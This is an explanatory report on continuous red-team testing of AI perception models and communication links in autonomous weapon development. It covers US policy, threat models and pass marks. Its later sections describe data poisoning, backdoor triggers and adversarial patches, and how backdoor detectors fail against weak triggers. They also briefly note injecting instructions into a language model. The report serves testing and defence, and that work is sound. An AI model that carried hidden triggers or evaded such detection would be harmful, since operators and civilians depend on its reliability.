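# Continuous Red-Team Testing of AI Models and Communications in Autonomous Weapon Development

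## What is tested, and by whom

In red-team testing, a group plays the enemy and attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. When the system is an autonomous weapon under development, the group can attack its AI layer or its communication stack. The AI layer consists of the trained models that perceive, classify, navigate or choose, and the data and software that produce and update them. The communication stack carries everything that passes between the weapon and its operators, and includes the radio, network, command messages, control station and update channel. An enemy who defeats either can make the weapon useless or cause it to strike people or objects its commander never meant to attack. The US defence department calls such a strike an unintended engagement.

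### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which an operator monitors and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank potential targets. A specific group means a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, rather than a model of tank.

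Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop", who approves each attack, or "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) matches these terms roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised types, and shows that they fit real weapons badly. United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, had been used in Libya against retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement.

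So the same hardware can fall into either class, depending on settings and orders. This matters to testers because an attacker who alters the settings, or cuts off the person who gives the orders, may change the weapon's class in flight. The definitions may also have changed, because the White House, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

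### One drone, from camera to operator and back

A hypothetical armed drone, small enough for two soldiers to launch, circles over an area and can dive on a target with a warhead. It has two modes. In supervised mode, it attacks only after an operator approves the target. In autonomous mode, which a commander can enable before launch, it may attack any vehicle of a listed type inside a boundary on the map until a set time, with or without radio contact. The autonomous mode makes it an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition.

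The drone's camera turns each frame into a grid of numbers. Onboard software passes the grid to a detector, a neural network trained on many thousands of labelled pictures. For each object, the detector returns a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.91". A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame so that the drone can follow the same vehicle. Navigation software works out the drone's position from satellite signals, motion sensors and the camera, then uses it to work out the vehicle's position. Finally, the decision software checks whether the score is high enough, the class is on the list and the position is inside the boundary. The AI layer includes all of this, along with the training pictures and the tools that use them to produce new versions of the models.

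In supervised mode, the drone now sends a request to its operator. The radio encrypts a compressed picture, the box, the label and the coordinates, and transmits them, directly or through a relay, to a ground control station, which draws the box on a screen. The operator compares the picture with what she knows about friendly troops and civilians nearby, and approves, rejects or aborts. The station sends her order back in a short message with a code that lets the drone's software check that the message came from the right station. If the link fails, the drone follows its programmed lost-link behaviour, which is to circle, fly home or, in autonomous mode, carry on. Between flights, a technician loads new maps, radio keys and model versions through the update channel.

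The operator therefore sees only a compressed picture of the vehicle that the detector has already labelled, and a false label or a doctored picture can mislead her as well as the software. Nathaniel Bastian, a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have concentrated too much on the model. He listed other places where an enemy could interfere, including the system's surroundings, sensors, data pipeline and data links. On the example drone, an enemy could do this by disguising a vehicle, dazzling the camera, corrupting the training pictures or disrupting the radio.

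### How red-team testing differs from its neighbours

Ordinary performance testing measures how often a drone does its job under stated conditions. Testers gather pictures of vehicles in desert, forest and snow, run the detector on them and count the correct detections. These tests do not include an opponent who reacts to the drone. A red team looks for conditions, however rare, in which the drone fails in a way that helps the enemy, and then tries to create them.

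Vulnerability scanning is narrower. A scanner compares software with a list of known faults, and on the example drone it might flag an outdated operating system in the control station. It would not show that an intruder could use that system to move the boundary on the map, and that the decision software would then accept vehicles in a village as targets. Such a sequence, from first access to final effect, is called an attack path, and finding one takes people with a goal in mind.

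In safety analysis, engineers list hazards such as a battery fire or an early detonation, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and add safeguards. They often base these estimates on how frequently parts fail. They can't estimate the likelihood of an attack this way, because an opponent chooses to attack when it is advantageous.

Practitioners disagree about how much red teaming should cover. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) uses the definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, in which an authorised group emulates a possible adversary's attack to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta define it more broadly as an exercise in challenging assumptions, which should begin when a system is first proposed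 and include asking whether it needs AI at all. They argue that attacking only what engineers have already built is too narrow.

A team working to the NIST definition would cut the example drone's link and record what happened. The broader kind of team would have asked, before anyone wrote the code, why a drone that has lost contact should keep permission to attack. Problems are much easier to fix at that stage. But a review without simulated attacks can't show how the finished weapon behaves under attack, so a development programme needs both early review and attack testing.

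### Accident and attack

The Department of Defense's definition of "failure" covers both accidents and attacks. It includes coding errors and human mistakes as well as decoys, enemy intrusion, jamming (drowning out a signal) and spoofing (replacing it with a false one). The cause makes no difference to the people a misdirected weapon hits, but it matters to testers because probability estimates that assume random faults don't hold when an opponent chooses the conditions.

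Let f be the detector, x an image drawn from the expected conditions, and y the correct label. The ordinary error rate is the probability that the detector gets such an image wrong:

R = P( f(x) ≠ y )

Now let A(x) be the set of altered images that an enemy could produce from x, for instance by fixing patterned panels to the vehicle. The error rate under attack is the probability that at least one of them works:

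R_adv = P( f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in A(x) )

R_adv is never smaller than R, since the enemy may also leave the image alone, and a low R does not guarantee a low R_adv. Suppose the detector misses 2 per cent of armoured vehicles. If two drones miss independently, both will miss the same vehicle four times in ten thousand (0.02 × 0.02). If the enemy has found a pattern that defeats the detector and both drones carry the same model, the second drone will probably miss too. Radio links also fail differently under attack. Rain blocks messages at random and the station can send them again, whereas a jammer can transmit just when the operator needs to abort.

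According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, much research on the robustness of military AI has dealt with natural degradation, in which conditions drift away from those in the training data. For example, a detector trained on summer pictures may fail in snow. Good results on natural degradation are weak evidence about R_adv.

### Developmental and operational testing

Weapon programmes test in two broad stages, and a red team can work in either. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. For the example drone, they might run the detector on recorded images, test the radio in a shielded chamber and fly a prototype over an empty range. In operational testing, the weapon's real users operate it under realistic conditions. For the drone, an ordinary infantry unit with its usual training would fly it against soldiers who are trying to defeat it.

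During development, the red team can usually have a high access level, meaning it knows much about the system and can query it freely. Repairs are also still cheap. But the team cannot yet learn whether a tired operator would notice a false picture, or what a platoon does when three drones lose their links at once. Operational testing can answer such questions, but by then fixing a serious fault may require reopening a finished design.

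### Two traditions that grew up apart

Red teams for networks descend from war games. Majumdar and colleagues trace the name to Kriegsspiel, a table-top game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, which handles American signals intelligence, began having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. "Tiger teams" did similar work in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, the practice spread through government and expanded beyond technical break-ins to include physical entry and deceiving staff.

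Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on trained models, is far younger and came out of research laboratories. DARPA dates the first demonstrations to 2014, when researchers showed that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output. Others then studied data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), model theft, and evasion (changing what a model senses so that it gives a wrong output). DARPA (2019) cited a model that read a visually altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, although a human would have recognized the sign easily.

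DARPA used that example to introduce Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), its programme to defend models against such attacks. Existing defences tended to stop only the attacks their designers had prepared for. In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, DARPA also criticised how researchers measured robustness, since simple measures might have no bearing on security, and promised scenario-based evaluations. Intel (2020) announced that it and the Georgia Institute of Technology would lead one team, with Intel as prime contractor for four years. Bruce Draper, GARD's manager, later told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, that the attacker wants to "fool an AI system" into behaving incorrectly.

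GARD's most lasting product was probably its tools, which DARPA released to the public (DARPA, 2021). They include the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing models against several classes of attack; Armory, a platform that runs repeatable evaluations of defences; and a set of images of real adversarial patches, printed patterns that disrupt a detector (ExecutiveGov, 2021). Repeatable evaluations let a weapon developer run the same attack on the next version of a model and compare the results. By March 2024, the programme was due to wind down within the fiscal year, and DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (DefenseScoop, 2024). That office can adapt them for defence uses, according to ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024). DARPA followed GARD in 2025 with SABER, which aims to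 red-team military ground vehicles and drones under battlefield conditions.

A cyber red team reports whether it got in and what it could do once inside, while a machine-learning researcher reports how far a model's accuracy fell. The researcher often has complete control of the data and full access to the model's workings, and DARPA warns that results obtained this way may not carry over to military operations. The two traditions had some early contact, as the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) included a synopsis of the GARD programme in *GARD* (2022). But Directive 3000.09 still lists cyber testing and AI robustness testing as separate items.

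### Who does the testing

The developer's own engineers usually attack the system first. They know the design better than anyone, but they share the assumptions that produced its faults and are under pressure to deliver on time. In the United States, the military service that wants the weapon must then ensure that it undergoes developmental and operational tests. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the developmental tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the operational tests and approves the operational test plans of the largest programmes. The Chief Digital and AI Office issues guidance on testing the AI.

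Independent red teams come from outside the programme. SIGNAL Media lists US Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and DOT&E among SABER's partners. Contractors supply skills the government lacks, as Intel did for GARD. However, a company that tests one weapon may hope to sell parts for the next.

This division of labour came under strain in 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut DOT&E's funds by two-thirds. Meanwhile, a Senate committee's draft law would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries, who study a defence and change their attack to defeat it. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through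 Project Agincourt* (National Law Review) names the Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems as the body to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Unlike DOT&E, which is outside the programmes, a body that both tests and deploys weapons has a reason to hurry.

### What "continuous" adds

A single test before fielding covers one version of the weapon against the attacks that one team thought of. If the developer retrains the example drone's detector a month later, the old result describes a model that is no longer in use. In continuous testing, testers run new attacks after events such as a model update, a change in the radio software, or the enemy's first use of a technique. Testers do not have to attack the drone every hour, though cyber teams do automate part of the work. Testing starts during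 development and continues after the weapon enters service.

Majumdar and colleagues insist that, besides repeating the attack, the organisation must record each finding, rank it by risk, repair it and check that the repair has not created a new problem. Without this loop, they write, red teaming is done only for show.

Evidence from real military projects suggests that the later part of the loop is weaker. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 such projects,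 and some of the ten were at an early stage.

### A mostly American record

These sources are American, as is much of the public record on the subject. The Pentagon cleared Directive 3000.09 for public release, Congress debates test budgets in the open, and DARPA advertises its programmes to attract bids from companies and universities. Policy documents from other governments and NATO set out rules and principles but do not describe red-team attacks on a weapon. The British defence ministry issued rules on dependable AI in 2024, and in 2021 NATO released a summary of its AI strategy and China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations forum. Some of what outsiders know about other countries' drones comes from their use in war. For example, the claim in Just Security that Russia has deployed an autonomous munition, the V2U, comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

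American openness also has limits. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed under the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In April 2026 it revised its doctrine on choosing targets, adding a chapter on AI, but did not publish the text. Bloomberg News saw the text and reported on it in an article that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Secrecy only partly explains the gaps. When DARPA made the case for SABER, it wrote that nobody had practically demonstrated the laboratory attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems remained largely unknown.

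## Setting the threat model and the standard to meet

Before a red team attacks the example drone, someone has to write down which enemy the team will play and what result counts as a pass. American programmes start from two public Pentagon documents, Directive 3000.09 and a testing manual from December 2024. Both set rules for real weapons, but neither reports test results or gives a numerical pass mark.

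### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense wants testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator. It must be robust enough to minimise the likelihood of failures and the harm they do.

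A scripted jammer that repeats the same pattern on every flight would not meet the first requirement, because it never adapts to the drone's reactions. The words "realistic and practicable" also limit the burden on the developer, since the red team need not try attacks that no plausible enemy could carry out. But the directive doesn't list plausible attacks, so each programme has to decide which ones count. To test the requirement to break off, testers can jam the drone's satellite positioning and radio at the same time in autonomous mode and see whether it stops attacking. Without either signal, the drone may be unable to determine whether it is still inside the boundary, and it can't contact an operator to check.

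The directive's definition of failure includes decoys, jamming, degraded communications and enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain, so a programme cannot easily test one layer and ignore the other. Infiltration could reach either layer, through a chip in the radio or a corrupted batch of training images. Minimising failure, in the directive's sense, means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which it does not define, while still accomplishing the mission. The mission requirement rules out a drone that avoids unintended engagements by never attacking.

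More specific testing rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, and whether or not its central test offices oversee the programme:

- Cyber testing must be iterative, so one round at the end of development is not enough.
- Tests must verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements", and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.
- After initial operational testing, engineers must test further changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. A new operating state, such as a revised lost-link behaviour, needs tests of its own.

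The military services must also design the AI to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

These rules are looser for the AI than for the rest of the weapon. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements, so the drone's radio should have a stated tolerance for jamming. For the AI, the directive uses that phrase only about implementing the Pentagon's ethical principles and responsible-AI strategy. The AI's robustness depends on the design requirements the programme wrote, so a detector with undemanding requirements can pass. KJZZ reports that in the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets.

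Some things an enemy could attack fall outside the directive. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so if a second, unarmed drone relays the example drone's radio messages, the testing rules do not cover the relay as a system in its own right. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work either. This matters for data poisoning, because pictures that researchers collect for an early prototype may later train the weapon's detector.

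### What Manual 5000.101 adds

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also called Manual 5000.101, added more detailed procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines whether a weapon survives attack and whether it destroys its targets. It includes cyber and electronic attack as well as gunfire.

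The manual divides the data for a model into four sets. Developers teach the model with training data, tune it with validation data and measure the finished model with test data, which they share with the government's testers. The testers keep a fourth, independent set to themselves. It shares no examples with the other three, must represent real operations, and includes both familiar and unfamiliar cases. It must also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. The testers are supposed to enlarge it over time.

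Withholding this set prevents developers from tuning the system to the test, whether or not they mean to. If the example drone's developers knew that the testers would use one kind of patterned panel, they could train the detector on that pattern and score well while leaving it vulnerable to others. The protection weakens with use, because whenever the testers explain a failure in enough detail for the developers to repair it, the developers learn something about the hidden set.

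Live-fire testing must include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. In interrogation, an attacker queries a model and learns from its answers. Security researchers generally use "extraction" for copying a model or recovering its training data by studying its outputs. The manual's glossary defines it more loosely, as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which also covers ordinary use of AI. A programme should therefore write its own definition into the threat model, or testers could meet the requirement without trying to steal anything.

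Under the manual, live-fire tests must include the four attacks, but tests of the AI model by itself only "may include" its performance under attack. A programme that did only the compulsory tests could find a weakness in its detector after engineers had already built the rest of the drone around it.

The manual's procedures concentrate on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because testing methods for it are the most mature. The example drone's detector was trained this way. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI. If the next version of the drone learned to dodge interceptors through reinforcement learning, by trial and error with a reward for each escape, an enemy might lead it into a bad manoeuvre through a series of situations that each look harmless. If a language model, a form of generative AI, turned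 the operator's spoken orders into a flight plan, an enemy might plant misleading instructions in text that the model reads.

The directive would still apply to both versions, so their developers would have to test them, but without official procedures for the parts that are hardest to test. The manual is not quite consistent on this point, because it tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", a fault it defines in terms of generated content.

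MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a newer instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 and covers the use of generative AI to write a weapon's software. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and give it the same or similar security testing as human-written code. They must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records would help a red team trace supply-chain attacks, but not test a language model on board the drone.

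### Whether these rules still apply

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, although it could have issued one without releasing it. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public statement of the standard, but a programme starting now should expect it to change. The memorandum also requires a review every year and requires the Pentagon to update related guidance to match, presumably including Manual 5000.101.

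It is unclear whether the next version will be stricter or looser on testing. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or compresses testing. Standard methods for testing national-security AI had a separate deadline of 3 October. Officials were to submit these for review before any publication, "at appropriate classification levels", so part of the answer may stay secret.

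The memorandum also treats the company that supplies the model as a possible attacker. It says neither an adversary nor a commercial entity should be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which US forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval.

The Arms Control Association reports that earlier in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon took coercive action against it. A threat model that follows the memorandum should therefore treat the supplier's update service as a possible route of attack.

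### A threat model for the example drone

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. The example drone needs more than one, because it will face different enemies. The table describes two invented threat models.

| | Front-line unit | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Protect its own armoured vehicles | Make the drone strike civilians or friendly troops |
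| Access level | Hidden-box: it can watch the drone and receive its radio signals | Nearly white-box: it has a captured drone and stolen design documents |
| Budget | Paint, panels, decoys and one jammer | A laboratory, radio engineers and an agent at a supplier |
| Time | A few weeks at the front | Two years, starting during development |
| Losses that count | Missed targets and lost drones | Unintended engagements and loss of control |

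The aim determines what the red team counts as a success. The front-line unit wins if the detector gives its vehicle any wrong label, or none. The intelligence service needs one particular mistake, such as a bus that the detector labels "armoured vehicle". If t is the label the attacker wants, and differs from the correct label y, the rate of successful attacks is

R_t = P( f(x′) = t for some x′ in A(x) )

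For the same images and the same possible alterations, R_t can't exceed R_adv, the error rate under attack, because causing one chosen error is at least as hard as causing any error. Reporting only R_t could make the detector look more robust than it is. But R_t measures how often the detector makes the mistakes that could kill the people on the bus, so the red team should report both rates.

The threat model also determines A(x), the set of altered images the enemy can produce. Adding decoys to a list that already contains paint and panels can raise R_adv but never lower it. Two developers can't usefully compare their error rates under attack unless they tested against the same set.

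A team with white-box access can calculate which small changes to an image disturb the detector most, while a team with hidden-box access has to guess and watch the result, or practise on a similar model of its own. Pentagon testers can often work with close to white-box access because the manual requires programme managers to give them the training data and the model's technical specifications. Under the manual, test organisations should also help shape contracts so that they can obtain the trained model itself.

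A hidden-box test may fairly imitate an enemy front-line unit on the first day of a war, but it becomes too optimistic once the enemy recovers a crashed drone and takes it apart. It therefore makes sense to start with white-box tests during development and use hidden-box tests later to estimate how long an attack would take a less informed enemy. The same choice arises with the radio. If the programme gives the red team a valid key, the team can spend its time finding out what a thief could do with it, but the test won't show how hard the key is to steal.

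Budget and time limit the number of attempts. Suppose one panel design in fifty defeats the detector, and the attacker picks designs at random. The chance that at least one of n designs works is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

Ten designs give the attacker an 18 per cent chance of success, and 150 give a 95 per cent chance. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better. So a red team that stops after ten designs and finds nothing has shown little about what an enemy could do in two years. An intelligence service that starts during development can also try to corrupt the training data. To play that role, the red team needs access to the data pipeline long before a drone is ready to fly.

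The list of losses determines when testers can end a run. If only a lost drone counts, they can stop as soon as the drone goes off course. If unintended engagements also count, they have to let the drone continue, with an inert warhead over an empty range, and see what it selects next.

The programme must also decide which components count as part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, even when that software does not run on the drone. The programme can use this wider definition in its threat model without waiting for the Pentagon to change its own. The threat model would then cover the relay and any remote server that adds vehicle types to the target list.

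A written threat model is also useful after testing. If the Pentagon's expectations about enemy countermeasures change substantially, the weapon may need a new senior review, and reviewers can judge the change only if someone recorded the original expectations.

### From "sufficient confidence" to a pass mark

If the red team attacks the drone in 200 runs and the drone selects a civilian vehicle in five of them, one official might find this result sufficient and another might find it appalling. Nothing in the directive would settle the disagreement. It contains no "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", although it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing their creation.

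The manual requires programmes to define criteria for an adequate test, such as how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real operating environment. It gives no figures for these criteria either. They measure the quality of the test, so a drone can fail a test that meets all of them.

A usable pass mark for the example drone might require 95 per cent confidence that version 4 of the detector, in autonomous mode, labels a civilian vehicle as armoured in no more than 1 per cent of attacked passes. The attacks would use panels from a white-box team that has had four weeks to prepare. The version number is needed because a developer could otherwise apply the result to a retrained model, and the manual warns that training twice on the same data can produce different models. Without the confidence level, ten clean passes might seem enough, whereas this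 pass mark would take about 300 independent passes without error.

The choice of measure matters as much as the number. The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose the drone's detector assesses 1,000 vehicles, 50 armoured and 950 civilian. It correctly labels 45 of the armoured vehicles and mislabels 19 civilian vehicles as armoured.

- Accuracy, the share of all vehicles that it labels correctly, is 97.6 per cent.
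- Recall, the share of armoured vehicles that it finds, is 90 per cent.
- Precision, the share of its "armoured" labels that are correct, is about 70 per cent.

This detector would pass a threshold of 95 per cent accuracy, although three in ten of the vehicles it marks as targets are civilian. An enemy who wanted to cause an unintended engagement would try to lower the detector's precision, so the pass mark for that threat should include a minimum precision.

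### Whether thresholds should be fixed

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that people under pressure to deliver can't quietly lower them after seeing the results. Fixed thresholds also let a programme compare one version of the drone with the next and give a contractor a definite target. Without them, the official who approves the weapon may not know how much risk she is accepting.

Recent guidance for a comparable group of systems, weapons that shoot down drones, suggests how a standard expressed in words can work under time pressure. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 that tells officials to grant interim approvals when testing points to "low or manageable risk". Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay. That is reasonable for troops already under attack from drones, but the memo sets numerical deadlines,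 such as a ten-day maximum for legal reviews, while describing risk only in adjectives. Approving officials can therefore interpret "manageable" however they need to. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued recent counter-drone guidance in November, so the details may have changed.

Opponents of fixed thresholds can point out that enemies keep changing their methods. A drone that met the threshold against last year's panels may fail against this year's, while its certificate still looks valid. Developers may also train for the listed attacks and neglect the rest. A single threshold can't suit every mission, since a commander might accept an error rate over an empty sea that could be indefensible over a town. The directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.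 An enemy who learned the threshold would also know roughly how often an attack should work, although the Pentagon could classify the figure.

Most of these objections apply to a permanent, universal number and are much weaker against a threshold set for one mission and one threat model, which expires when either changes. Someone other than the developer should set the threshold before testing begins and record the reasons for any later change. This would take skilled people, whom the Pentagon may lack. Its responsible-AI division had permission to hire ten staff in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ.

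Error rates also suit some attacks better than others. A detector's response to a painted panel varies with light, distance and angle, so it makes sense to count failures over many passes. But a flaw in how the drone checks its orders may be exploitable every time. If the drone accepts one attack order forged by the red team, another hundred attempts would add little, and the programme should treat the drone as having failed until engineers fix the flaw.

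## Testing the AI models

A developer collects pictures, trains a detector on them, packages it for the drone's small computer, installs it and uses it. An enemy can interfere at each stage, and each needs a different test. The experiments described here used laboratory models, simulated aerial images, toy vehicles and ordinary cars rather than weapons, so their results show which attacks can work but not how often the example drone would fail.

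### Data collection

An attacker might poison the example drone's training data by breaking into the server that stores the pictures, bribing a labeller or posting doctored pictures where developers will find them. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which invited bids for the SABER programme, describes a form of poisoning that ordinary tests could easily miss. An intruder corrupts the data used to retrain a perception model so that the model performs badly in one environment but still does well on test ranges.

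Let D be the clean training set, with n examples, and P the attacker's false examples. Training on both produces a model θ(D ∪ P). The attacker wants to

maximise L( θ(D ∪ P), T ) over P, with |P| ≤ εn

Here T is the set of situations the attacker cares about, such as armoured vehicles in forest, and L is the model's average error on them. ε is the maximum number of false examples the attacker can insert, as a fraction of the clean set. A careful attacker would also keep the error outside T almost unchanged.

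To simulate data poisoning, a red team can plant a known number of false examples in a copy of the dataset, then let the engineers clean the data and train as usual. The team then counts how many false examples the engineers caught and measures how far performance fell on the test set T. It needs to compare several models trained with the planted examples to several trained without them, because retraining can change a model's performance even when the data stays the same.

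Average scores can hide the effects of poisoning. Suppose forest scenes make up 2 per cent of the test pictures, and poisoning cuts recall there from 90 to 40 per cent. Overall recall falls only from 90 to 89 per cent, which looks like ordinary variation. Testers can also miss poisoning if they take their test pictures from the collection that the attacker corrupted, because the false labels will match the model's false answers. The Pentagon's independent test set protects against this only if someone gathers and labels it separately.

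### Training

A backdoor is more selective than general poisoning. The detector might work normally except that it labels any vehicle with an orange stripe on its roof as a civilian lorry. An attacker can plant this behaviour through poisoned pictures, or directly if he works for the company that trains the model. A developer can also import a backdoor by starting from somebody else's pre-trained model.

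Testers need two measurements. If τ(x) is the image x with the trigger added, and t is the label the attacker wants, they are

clean accuracy = P( f(x) = y )

attack success = P( f(τ(x)) = t )

Ordinary testing measures only clean accuracy, which a well-made backdoor hardly affects. Testers must know the trigger to measure attack success, so they need a way to find backdoors whose triggers they have never seen.

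The largest public trial of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. The evaluators trained many models, some clean and some with planted backdoors. Research teams submitted software to tell the two kinds apart, and the evaluators ran it on models that the teams had not seen. The main score was the probability that the software would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

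The teams settled on two methods:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and worked best on small models when the team had others to compare them with. It became much less effective on large models.
- Trigger inversion works backwards, searching for a change to the input that would set off hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing, but was arguably the more successful method in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

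A high score in TrojAI did not guarantee success against a slightly different attacker. Most of the planted backdoors worked nearly every time, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute also tested the detection software on weaker ones. The median score fell by less than 0.05 for question-answering models. Four detectors had scored a perfect 1 on a later group of language models, but on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time, the scores varied widely and the worst was close to guessing.

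Unreliable triggers can still be useful to an enemy. If the orange stripe works on 30 per cent of passes, and the passes are independent, the chance that it works at least once in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Triggers this unreliable can also look innocent. In a 2024 competition that TrojAI researchers entered, the organisers planted 16 backdoors in an image classifier. Small patches pasted into the picture triggered the hidden behaviour 92 to 98 per cent of the time, while everyday objects, such as a fork or a chair, triggered it 18 to 43 per cent of the time.

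Human inspectors don't always know what to look for, even after a trigger has been recovered. The TrojAI researchers' competition entry turned each suspected trigger into a picture, and the organisers asked 100 people to identify it from eight options. Ninety-two per cent correctly identified a clownfish patch, but only 5 per cent identified an elephant-skin texture, which is worse than random guessing.

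Tests can also raise false alarms, because clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behave much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. An enemy could exploit one, so a tester should not dismiss it just because nobody planted it. But natural trojans make it hard to prove sabotage, which matters if the programme is deciding whether to trust a supplier.

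The detection software also tended to become tailored to the models in each round, and was very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. A weapon programme would therefore have to test the software on backdoored copies of its own detector before relying on a finding of no backdoor. If the programme found a backdoor, it could not be sure of removing it completely without harming normal performance, because TrojAI found no method that guaranteed this.

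### Packaging

The trained detector is probably too large for the drone's computer, so engineers compress it, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits, and convert it into a format that the drone's chip can run. An attacker with access to this step could replace the model file or change the parameters. TrojAI also studied backdoors in a model's architecture, the plan of how its layers connect. Someone checking only the training pictures would not find these backdoors.

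Compression can change the detector's behaviour without any attacker. If the decision software requires a confidence of 0.50, and compression lowers a vehicle's score from 0.51 to 0.49, the drone will ignore a vehicle that the laboratory version would have attacked. The Department of Defense therefore tells testers to consider the effects of compression and conversion. They can run the same images through both versions and measure the rate of disagreement:

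P( f_lab(x) ≠ f_drone(x) )

This comparison of the laboratory and deployed versions of the detector should include attacked images. An attack often pushes scores close to the threshold, where small numerical differences are most likely to change the result, so two versions that agree on clean images can disagree under attack. If a red team attacks only the laboratory version, its findings may not apply to the deployed one.

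The red team can also alter the packaged file and check whether the drone refuses to load it, since a digital signature should expose the change. A valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it, so a detector that acquired a backdoor during training will still pass.

### Deployment

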